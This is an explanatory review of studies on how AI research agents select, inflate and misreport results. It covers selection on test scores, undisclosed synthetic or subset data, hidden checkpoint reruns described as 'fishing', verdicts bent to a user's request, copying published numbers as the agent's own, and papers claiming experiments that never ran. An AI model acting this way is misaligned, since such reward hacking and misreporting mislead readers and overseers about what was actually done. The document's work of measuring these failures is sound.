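With the original test scores, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate. After the reversal, it picked that candidate about half the time. The test scores influenced Agent Laboratory less. It still picked the best candidate most often, although its choices of the worst one rose from 2 to 20 out of 200. Part of the difference may be due to how the systems evaluate candidates. Agent Laboratory scores each one separately, while The AI Scientist v2 looks at all five together, which makes an outstanding test score easy to spot.

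The paper's significance tests treat the 200 choices as independent, but they are ten repeats of 20 projects and so provide less information than 200 independent observations would. The jump from 0% to 49% is far too large for this to matter much. An experiment that does poorly in training and very well on the test set, as the reversed candidates did, probably contains a mistake. A careful researcher would look for the mistake before reporting anything, but the AI Scientist v2 often promoted the experiment instead.

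This experiment shows what the systems choose when they can see the test scores, but it doesn't measure how much the scores in their finished papers are inflated. The obvious fix is to hide the test scores from the part of the system that makes the choice, just as human researchers are supposed to choose without looking at them.

### Benchmarks, datasets and metrics

A report can also become one-sided before there are any results. Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of their task, from very easy to very hard, and asked the systems to choose four as benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods. The versions had meaningless five-letter names and appeared in random order. In one condition, the prompt also listed the best earlier score on each benchmark. The researchers had invented these scores and made them higher for easier benchmarks, so the systems could use them to tell which benchmarks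 were easy.

Without the earlier scores, The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across five difficulty levels, with 18.0% in the easiest. With the scores, the easiest level's share was 47.1%, and the share of the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. These figures cover only the research ideas that named a benchmark, roughly one in three. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks. It mostly took the first four on the list, in 82.4% of runs with the earlier scores and 79.6% without. This is a poor way to choose, but it didn't make the results look better because the list was in random order.

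It would be too harsh to call The AI Scientist v2's choices cherry-picking, because the system made them while it was still writing its research idea, before it had run its method on anything. Easy benchmarks also aren't clearly a good way to make a method look impressive, because a high earlier score is harder to beat. The prompt asked for benchmarks that suited the "algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable selection but doesn't explain why showing the earlier scores made such a difference. Still, someone who reads that a method got high accuracy on four benchmarks will be less impressed on learning that sixteen others were available and that most of them were harder.

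In the third experiment, Luo and colleagues checked whether the system cheated by using the test labels in training. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set at random. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with every flipped label. A score well above that would suggest cheating.

They ran each system 20 times and found no such peeking. (Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that they had observed it, but the paper lists the scores run by run and concludes that neither system did it.) But four of The AI Scientist v2's runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, which no program could legitimately reach on the noisy data. In these runs and one other, the system had used only part of the data provided or had made up a dataset. Agent Laboratory did this twice.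 In one run it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, although the ceiling was 70%. In the other it created synthetic data, and its records give faster training or prototyping as the reason.

Neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either. This is a more drastic omission than leaving out a failed run, because the required evaluation never took place and the reader has no reason to suspect that. Using a small dataset to check that the code works is sensible, and a sentence disclosing that use would have prevented the misunderstanding.

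Luo and colleagues also looked for selective reporting of metrics, the formulas that turn a program's right and wrong answers into a score. They invented two equally reasonable metrics, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They could make either score lower than the other by flipping labels mainly in one kind of row. A system that reported selectively would include only the higher score.

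A test of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 found no evidence that they deliberately misused metrics. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less favourable of the two. When the colour metric came first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both metrics in 16 of its 40 runs and reported something else, such as a measure it had devised itself. This looks more like carelessness than strategy, but a reader who sees an unfamiliar metric in a paper can't tell whether the system picked it carelessly or tried the usual ones first.

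### What later agents do

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025. The research group Epoch AI has evidence that some stronger models also select which results to report, and that they understand what they are doing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch evaluation that asked agents to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training that a language model gets after learning from a large body of text. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch then compared their gains with those of a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

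Both agents had trouble making progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which let post hoc selection bias make a useless technique look good. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds in its account of the study that the agents submitted the best result on each dataset.

The agents' transcripts show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from partway through training). Yet in its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. Sol didn't mention them at all in its write-up.

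After Epoch's researchers excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique showed no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. That fell to 15% when the researchers counted only the legitimate part of the gain and accounted for the technique making training slower.

In the 2025 systems, people had built the selection into the software. A tree search is supposed to keep the best node. But the InnovationEval agents came up with the reruns themselves, so removing a faulty selection step from the software wouldn't have stopped them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It's unclear, they say, how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the report misleads readers in the same way in either case.

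Owen and Bye also tested newer models, which had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of the researchers' technique, but never mentioned where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and abandoned it after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

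InnovationEval shows that an agent can know its selection is misleading and still not disclose that selection in the report. It covers only one research problem and a handful of agents, so it can't show how common this is.

### How much the best run exaggerates

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one. Its score varies from run to run in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. If someone runs it *n* times and reports only the best run, the score will on average exceed the method's true average by

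$E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$

points. Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a run scores below *x*. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Any of the *n* runs could be the best one, it scores *x* with density φ(*x*), and the other *n* − 1 runs must all score lower.

| Number of runs | Average advantage of the best run | Chance that it beats one run of the old method |
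|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 points | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 points | 99% |

The last column comes from counting runs. If the new method gets ten runs and an equally good old method gets one, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to come first, so the new method wins ten times in eleven. Its score advantage grows slowly, with only about one more point gained by going from 10 runs to 100, so an author can get most of the benefit with a few quick reruns.

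Choosing the best run separately for each dataset exaggerates results more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose an agent does ten runs on four datasets, and scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point on each. If it picks the run with the best average, it will exaggerate that average by about 0.77 points, because good luck on one dataset tends to cancel bad luck on another. If it picks the best run for each dataset, it will exaggerate every score by about 1.54 points, and the resulting row of scores may be one that no single run achieved.

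Whether a point or two matters depends on how large the real differences are. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, estimates that telling apart the agents it compared on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. If that estimate assumes the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the true differences are about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Reporting the best of three runs for only one of two identical agents would produce a larger gap, 0.85 standard deviations on average.

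The same benchmark illustrates why rerunning an experiment on the same data isn't enough. The agents tuned their work on one year's data, and when the researchers scored it on a later year, the gains shrank by two thirds. Runs that broke the task's rules also produced a disproportionate share of the highest scores. Picking the top score therefore favours runs whose scores were raised by rule-breaking, programming errors or luck. The table above accounts only for luck, so the true exaggeration can be larger.

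Reporting a best run is acceptable as long as the author says so. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of how innovative AI agents are, states that it reports the best of three runs for each agent. A reader who knows how much the runs vary can correct for the selection. Comparisons between the agents are also roughly fair because each had three tries, although only valid submissions count, so an agent that fails twice gets no benefit from the selection. Readers of Sol's write-up couldn't make this correction because they didn't know it was needed.

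### Choosing among finished papers

People can also choose among AI-written papers after the system finishes them. Yamada and colleagues did this when testing whether The AI Scientist v2 could get a paper through peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

The system generated about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to encourage more practical topics. The team chose three. They ran the whole system several times on each idea, with a different random seed for each run, then read the complete manuscripts it produced and submitted the best one for each idea. One of the three submissions received reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the workshop rejected the other two. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as they had agreed with the organizers.

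Yamada and colleagues disclose all of this, and say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not how often it could. That's reasonable for a demonstration, but it means "one in three" is not a success rate for the system. Three papers are also a tiny sample, compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. And these three were the best of a larger number of manuscripts, sent to a kind of venue that typically accepts 60–80% of submissions.

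They compare their role to that of a professor who reviews many students' work and decides what is ready to submit. But a professor's students usually work on different questions. Here, several manuscripts came from the same idea, so their selection is more like that of the hypothetical lab, which tried each idea up to five times and reported only the best try.

The accepted paper, however, reported a failure. Before running the experiments, the system had written down its hypothesis that a certain penalty during training would help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The experiments showed that the penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt. So a failed prediction can make it through the pipeline. But the workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", existed to collect negative and unexpected results. Someone choosing manuscripts for it has good reason to pick a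 clear failure, while for most other venues they would have reason to pick a success.

The original idea included tests on machine translation and on turning questions into formal queries, along with two standard benchmarks for this kind of generalization, but the accepted paper covers only artificial arithmetic problems. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the system tried the other tests and failed or never attempted them. The paper's reviewers asked for experiments on more tasks.

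Yamada and colleagues published all three submissions, including the two that were rejected, but an author under less scrutiny wouldn't have to. Luo and colleagues warn that the acceptance of AI-written papers gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to flood journals and conferences with them under their own names. If such a researcher submits fifty papers and three get in, readers will see only those three, each with a hypothesis and a result that supports it.

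## Do the stated conclusions and mechanisms follow from the system's own data?

A report that includes every analysis the system ran can still mislead if the data don't support its conclusion about the hypothesis. Most papers also explain why the results came out as they did, and the data may not support that explanation either.

A report has three layers. The estimates are the measured quantities, such as a half-point rise in mood among the apple eaters. The verdict is the judgment of whether the estimates support the hypothesis. The explanation, or mechanism claim, is the proposed reason for the result, such as that apples improve mood by steadying blood sugar. Wrong estimates usually spoil the verdict and the explanation too, but an agent can also measure everything properly and then announce a verdict that its estimates don't support, or an explanation that they contradict.

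### From the estimates to the verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt can change an agent's estimates, its verdict, or both. The agents tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used immigration figures for each country and an international survey that asks whether the government should, for example, provide jobs or reduce income differences. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

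The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and wrote a conclusion, with no human help. Each agent did 20 runs under each of three prompts. The first, a neutral prompt, gave only the task. The second added that the agent was a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

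The table gives the number of runs in which the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had very little effect. Both agents' average estimate moved slightly away from the hypothesis, from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations, and the changes in their verdicts are small enough to be due to chance.

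The instruction to find support greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 18, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% in an average run, which could be due to chance. With this instruction, Claude Code nearly always declared the hypothesis supported, even though about three quarters of the estimates in an average run did not significantly support it.

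Claude Code selected favourable results because the user asked for them, but the request didn't require it to conclude that the evidence favours the hypothesis. An honest report could have presented the selected results and added that most of the others showed nothing. Codex got the same instruction and still usually concluded that the data didn't support the hypothesis.

### Rules for reaching a verdict

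An agent has a lot of freedom over the verdict because each run produces many estimates. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code averaged 53 per run and Codex 18. The estimates used different survey questions, countries and measures of immigration, and they didn't all support the same conclusion. An analyst needs a decision rule to turn them into one verdict. One rule in Claude Code's plans under the neutral prompt was to declare support if at least four of the six survey questions showed a negative and statistically significant effect.

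That rule is very strict and would miss many real effects. If immigration had no effect and the six questions were independent, the rule would give a false verdict of support less than once in 100,000 tries. A looser rule might require only that four of the six effects be negative, significant or not. Under the same assumptions, it would give a false verdict of support about a third of the time. Both rules can sound reasonable in a paper, and an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the estimates can often get the verdict they want.

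In a few runs, Claude Code chose how to judge its results after seeing them. In one, it committed to a counting rule after finding that 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction. These effects were estimated from the same surveys, so they aren't independent, and an accident that pushes one of them down tends to push the others down too. The count is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for 18 independent effects, which would agree this well by chance only about once in 1,500 tries. In another run, Claude Code acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarized the results, then chose a loose count over the test that its main analysis called for, which was not significant.

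Alizadeh and colleagues found such softening of the rules in only three runs. They attribute the change in verdicts mainly to an increase in plans with no rule, from 9 of 20 under the neutral prompt to 12 of 20 under the instruction.

The counts don't fit this explanation very well. Under the neutral prompt, 2 of the 9 runs without a rule declared support. If the instruction had only removed rules from three more plans, about 3 of 20 runs would have declared support, but 18 did. At least six of the eight runs that wrote a rule under the instruction declared support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. The conclusions changed more than the plans did. Half of the conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a rule from the plan, but only 2 of 20 did under the instruction. It looks as if Claude Code mostly wrote rules and then ignored them, although some of the eight rules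 may have been easier to satisfy.

Codex's results also count against the explanation. None of its neutral plans had a section setting out a decision rule, yet its verdicts barely changed, so lacking a rule evidently doesn't make an agent easy to steer. Codex did shift somewhat towards rules under which a significant negative effect for either of two immigration measures counts as support, which gives two chances for a false positive instead of one.

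Human verdicts don't closely follow the estimates either. Among the 73 teams, the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. But nobody told those teams to look for support, so the comparison can't show whether people would have resisted the instruction better than Claude Code did. The experiment also covers a single research question, and only one of the two agents changed its verdicts much. Still, it shows that someone who audits an agent's estimates but skips its conclusion can miss a nearly complete reversal in its verdicts.

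### A verdict with no estimate behind it

Unlike that experiment, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included tasks where no honest estimate was possible. It gave Claude Code and Codex, running slightly older models, the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. For ten of these, some of the data or code was missing, and the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced from these materials.

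The agents did every task three times in each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the data and code. In the second, they also had the published paper. In the third, they were also told to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones.

| Accuracy | Data and code | With the paper | With the paper and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
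| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

With only the data and code, both agents recognized every impossible task. Once they had the paper, they sometimes copied the published number and presented it as their own result.

Seeing the expected answer in the paper reduced Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks from 100% to 63.3%. Adding the instruction then raised it to 70%, a gain of 2 correct answers out of 30. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the instruction as reducing accuracy from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. The instruction reduced accuracy only for Codex, from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18.

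The same problem makes the improvement on the full set of tasks hard to interpret. Codex was much more accurate with the instruction, partly because it rarely gave up. Its failure rate was 17.8% with the data and code alone, 12.2% with the paper and 0.5% with the instruction. But most of the published numbers are correct, so an agent that copies one will usually score a point. The accuracy figures therefore don't show which numbers Codex computed and which it read in the paper. Copying is always wrong on the ten impossible tasks, so they are better evidence than the other 211 of whether a reported number came from the agent's own work.

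### Right results, wrong physics

A wrong explanation is harder to catch than a wrong verdict, because someone has to know the right one. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used a simulation in which the physics was already understood. The agent could simulate particles passing a light detector buried in ice. It had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons, the particles of light, could distinguish muons from electrons. (A muon is a heavier relative of the electron.)

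A muon flies straight through the ice and gives off light at a fixed angle. One short stretch of its path sends light directly at the detector, so a burst of photons arrives within a few nanoseconds, followed by some stragglers. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, and their light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to tell the two apart is therefore to measure how much of the light arrives almost immediately:

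$f_{\text{early}}(W)=\frac{\text{number of photons arriving less than }W\text{ after the first}}{\text{number of photons in the event}}$

With *W* set to one nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres from the detector, this early fraction was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, under four prompts. One prompt only asked the question. Another added a five-step procedure that included a section on what could be wrong. A third supplied the early fraction and the physics behind it. The fourth gave partly false background, including the claim that electrons have the higher early fraction.

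An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's data supported its result but either contradicted its explanation or did not support the explanation as broadly as the agent claimed.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Right measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
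| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

These totals overstate how well the agents explained their results. In seven episodes the agent attached no explanation to its final measure, so no explanation could fail. In seven others the prompt supplied the physics. That leaves 14 episodes in which the agent had to find its own explanation, and eight of those explanations failed. The table omits one of the eight because its result failed too. The five-step procedure seems to have worked for Claude mainly because four of the five agents abandoned arrival times for another measure, such as the number of photons, and attached no explanation to it.

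In Episode 19, which had the partly false background, Claude was both careful and careless in the same report. It computed the early fraction, found it was higher for muons, and correctly rejected the claim about electrons. It then recommended a different measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times within each event. It explained that light from different parts of the muon's long track reaches the detector at different times, which should produce a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds.

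Claude's own table contradicted this. At 10 metres, where the explanation predicts the clearest difference, the spread was nearly the same for muons (6.73 nanoseconds) and electrons (6.52). Claude also dismissed the early fraction as unreliable in direction, although muons had the higher value at all three distances in its table.

The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, which gave the recommendation some support. But most of the spread came from a small number of late photons, not from the length of the track. When Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, the muons' spread at 10 metres fell from 7.2 nanoseconds to 2.6. If the whole track were producing the spread, removing so few photons shouldn't have made such a difference.

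Three of the five agents that got only the question shared a different mistake. They also measured early light, but they defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon. By that measure, electrons had more early light at 10 metres (0.92 against 0.69), so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst.

Electron events typically had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a very late one. A very late photon lengthens the time between the first and last arrivals, so nearly all the photons fall in the first quarter of that time, even without an early burst. The agents had therefore mostly measured the number of photons. When Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond of the same events, muons were ahead, as the physics predicts. None of the three agents had made that comparison.

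These agents noticed that their measure faded with distance, and they limited their claims to the range where it worked. Their explanation was still wrong, and a reader might well trust it more because the claims were carefully limited.

### Trying the explanation under other conditions

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, in which a reviewer uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction about conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. The prediction must have a direction, such as "muons will have the larger spread at 10 metres". The reviewer then looks up or runs that case. If the prediction fails, a person examines the explanation before anyone accepts it.

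In episode 19 this test would have taken a minute, because Claude's table already had the figures for 10 metres. Novy-Marx and Velikov planned the same kind of test for the explanations in their finance papers.

The check caught four of the seven wrong explanations but missed the three that relied on the badly defined early fraction. Eulig caught those three by computing the proper early fraction on the same data. This works for a known problem, where the right measure is known beforehand, but does not help with a real discovery.

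Eulig designed both checks after deciding which episodes were wrong, so catching all seven doesn't establish a detection rate. It also doesn't show how often the checks would flag a sound explanation, and one of the seven cases suggests that this could happen fairly often. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the spread was a robust indicator, although electrons had a slightly larger spread than muons at 25 metres in its own run. That result meant the claim of robustness wasn't justified. But when Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres. The prediction was right, and it failed the check because a single run of 50 events was too noisy.

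Single runs at that distance put the two particles in the wrong order 5 times out of 26, so a reviewer who relied on one such run would reject a correct prediction about one time in five. Running more events would fix this but would take longer. Passing the check is also only weak evidence for the explanation, because a wrong explanation can make a correct prediction.

The study is small, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one for each Gemini model, all on one problem in one simulation. Eulig alone judged the explanations. The Gemini models also ran in different software from Claude, so differences between them may not be due to the models. Eulig claims only to show that the failure exists, and this claim is quite convincing because anyone can recheck the numbers behind each judgement in the published data.

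### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

The agent in episode 19 had the contrary evidence in its own table. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this pattern on a much larger scale. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution when only a limited amount is available to test.

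A language model then labelled the steps in the agents' records, marking where an agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, ran a test or changed its mind, and which earlier steps each one drew on. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and designed no test for it, and this rose to 63% on the tasks that called for hypotheses. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in 7%, it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis.

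Some of this behavior is probably harmless. An agent that is right from the start has nothing to revise, and a procedure can produce output that nobody needs. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of records on the procedural tasks, compared with 60% on the tasks that called for hypotheses, which suggests that not every ignored result was a serious lapse. A human chemist's notes might not score well on these measures either. But 60% is still high for tasks whose main purpose is to use the evidence.

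Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models tested, alongside GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current rates. Eulig's study used a newer Claude model and found similar behaviour, though in far fewer episodes.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two good steps improved performance on procedural tasks, but on tasks that called for hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. So a good start didn't lead them to handle the rest of the evidence well. The study measured how agents work, not what their reports claim, but an agent can't weigh evidence in its report that it ignored during the work.

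### Bugs presented as discoveries

Sometimes an agent ignores evidence that its experiment is broken. This can lead to "bug-as-insight reframing", in which a programming error produces a strange result and the report explains it as a discovery.

Eulig uses the term in a list of seven failures of automated research, which he credits to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist. The documentation of *academic-research-skills*, a set of research tools for Claude Code, has the same list in the same order and places it in the paper's limitations section. That section mentions problems including incorrect implementations, errors in experiments, a lack of methodological rigour and inaccurate citations, and directs readers to the supplement for a full analysis. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system's experiments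 contain bugs, but their limitations section doesn't use the term or describe bugs being presented as insights.

A spectacular result may be more likely to come from a bug than from a real improvement. Suppose that 10 experiments in 100 contain a serious bug, that half of these bugs produce a spectacular improvement, and that 2 of the 90 sound experiments produce a real one. Then five of the seven spectacular results come from bugs. These numbers are invented, but anyone who has written research code will find them believable. An agent that looks for bugs only when a result is disappointing makes the problem worse, because it fixes only the bugs that lower its score. It can then easily write a plausible explanation for a false improvement, just as Claude wrote one for every stock signal.

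In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw several mistakes of this general kind when they tried to have AI agents write four machine learning papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the four projects failed.

In one case, the agents went ahead with testing a hypothesis even though their baseline, the existing method that the new one had to beat, was performing 95% below its established level. If a method normally scores 100 and a broken copy scores 5, a new method that scores 10 doubles the baseline but is still far worse than the working method. A paper could report both scores correctly and wrongly conclude that the new method is an improvement.

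In another project, the experiment had completed only 1% of its training steps when it ran into computing limits, so Claude Code replaced the planned method with a simpler and more familiar one. Any conclusion about the original idea would then have been based on a test of a different method. The project failed when the agents evaluated its results, so it produced no paper.

The agents also regularly reported success when the results showed obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra found that the evaluating model relied on summary files written during the experiments and didn't examine the raw logs, so it picked up the encouraging headline figures and missed the underlying problems. When Claude Code wrote the papers, it called the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results.

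They suspect the cause is training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. They also didn't count how often each failure occurred, and four projects would be too few for a reliable rate anyway. They advise making the evaluator work from raw logs and original data, which seems sensible whatever the cause.

The fourth project produced a paper on why a plausible method of detecting harmful prompts doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it. But even in this project, the agents failed to flag faulty output until a person stepped in. The published wording also wasn't entirely the agents' own, because the researchers edited the paper with Claude Code before submission to tone down its optimistic claims.

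## How often do AI-written reports misdescribe the work behind them?

Trehan and Chopra's four projects show that agents misreport their work, but not how often. Several larger studies from 2026 measure the rate. Most of them count any mismatch between a paper and the work behind it, whether or not it involves HARKing. The best figures on HARKing itself still come from studies of human researchers.

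### The human baseline

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked American psychologists whether they had ever reported an unexpected finding as having been predicted from the start. Of those offered no incentive for honesty, 27% said yes, compared with 35% of those told that truthful answers would bring a larger donation to charity. The 27% figure is the lowest of the six survey results that Rubin averaged to get 43%.

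These are percentages of researchers, not of papers, and the two can differ widely. Suppose every researcher has written 20 papers. If they are all equally likely to HARK in each paper, a chance of just under 3% per paper is enough for 43% of them to have done it at least once. If instead 43% of researchers HARK in every paper and the rest never do, 43% of papers are HARKed. Both cases would produce the same survey result.

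In *The Chrysalis Effect* (2017), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues compared management dissertations with the journal articles that came out of them. The dissertations had 0.82 supported hypotheses for every unsupported one, and the articles had 1.94, so the share of hypotheses that the data supported rose from 45% to 66%. Authors had dropped hypotheses that failed, added ones that succeeded, reversed some predictions and sometimes altered the data. The need to fit a dissertation into a shorter article doesn't explain why they cut unsupported hypotheses more readily than supported ones.

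Human-written papers also contain numerical errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, which found that about half of the papers contained at least one p-value that didn't match the test statistic reported with it. Error rates in AI-written papers should therefore be compared with actual human error rates rather than with zero.

### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

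*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents 15 research problems with no published answer. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. The fields ranged from quantum computing to materials science, and all the experiments could run on a computer. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer fails.

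For each problem, the agent got the original paper, its code and data, and instructions that listed everything the graders would check. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. It had to submit a paper, the code and the logs.

Each problem had two grading checklists, which an AI model drafted and the scientists corrected. One covered integrity, such as whether every number in the paper traced to a log. The other covered whether the submission was complete and met the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times. An item passed if at least three of the four gradings passed it, and a submission had to pass every integrity item to pass the integrity check.

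None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
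| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper and the code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Test data was used during development in 23 submissions, 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the existing methods they competed with. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as though the code had computed them.

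Lee and colleagues call the 114 submissions "not honest", which seems too strong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the judge's notes includes a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. Readers would want these errors fixed, but many human papers surely contain a few like them.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes the agents look worse. Submissions failed 469 of 2,376 integrity items, or about a fifth. Each submission had about 18 items, so an agent that passed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass all of them only about 15% of the time. But the rule's strictness isn't the main reason so few submissions pass. Lowering the threshold to 90% of items raises the number that pass from 21 to 31, but all 31 come from the same three agents, and the other six still have none.

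Agents differ widely in how accurately they report their work, and the length of their runs explains little of the difference. Submissions that passed came from shorter runs, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for those that failed, but this was because the more accurate agents were also faster. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and adjusted for task difficulty, run length was no longer linked to passing.

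Lee and colleagues read the trace logs of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods under two settings, but its launch script included them under only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, using the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never been run. An agent can easily claim work it didn't do in this way, without intending to deceive.

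In 34 of the 64, the agent saw that it had missed a requirement and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its new method beat the old one on one split of the data, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three materials it hadn't been tuned for. It made those results the subject of its paper. The benchmark counts this as a failure to backtrack, and perhaps a better researcher would have gone back and improved the method. But the agent did report its unfavorable results, as the lab in Colquhoun's example should have done with its failed attempts.

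### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

The third headline failure, claiming work that was never done, suggests that the agent fabricated numbers or experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know how many of the unsupported numbers were fabricated and how many were misattributed, meaning that the agent had produced the number but reported it for the wrong experiment, metric or run.

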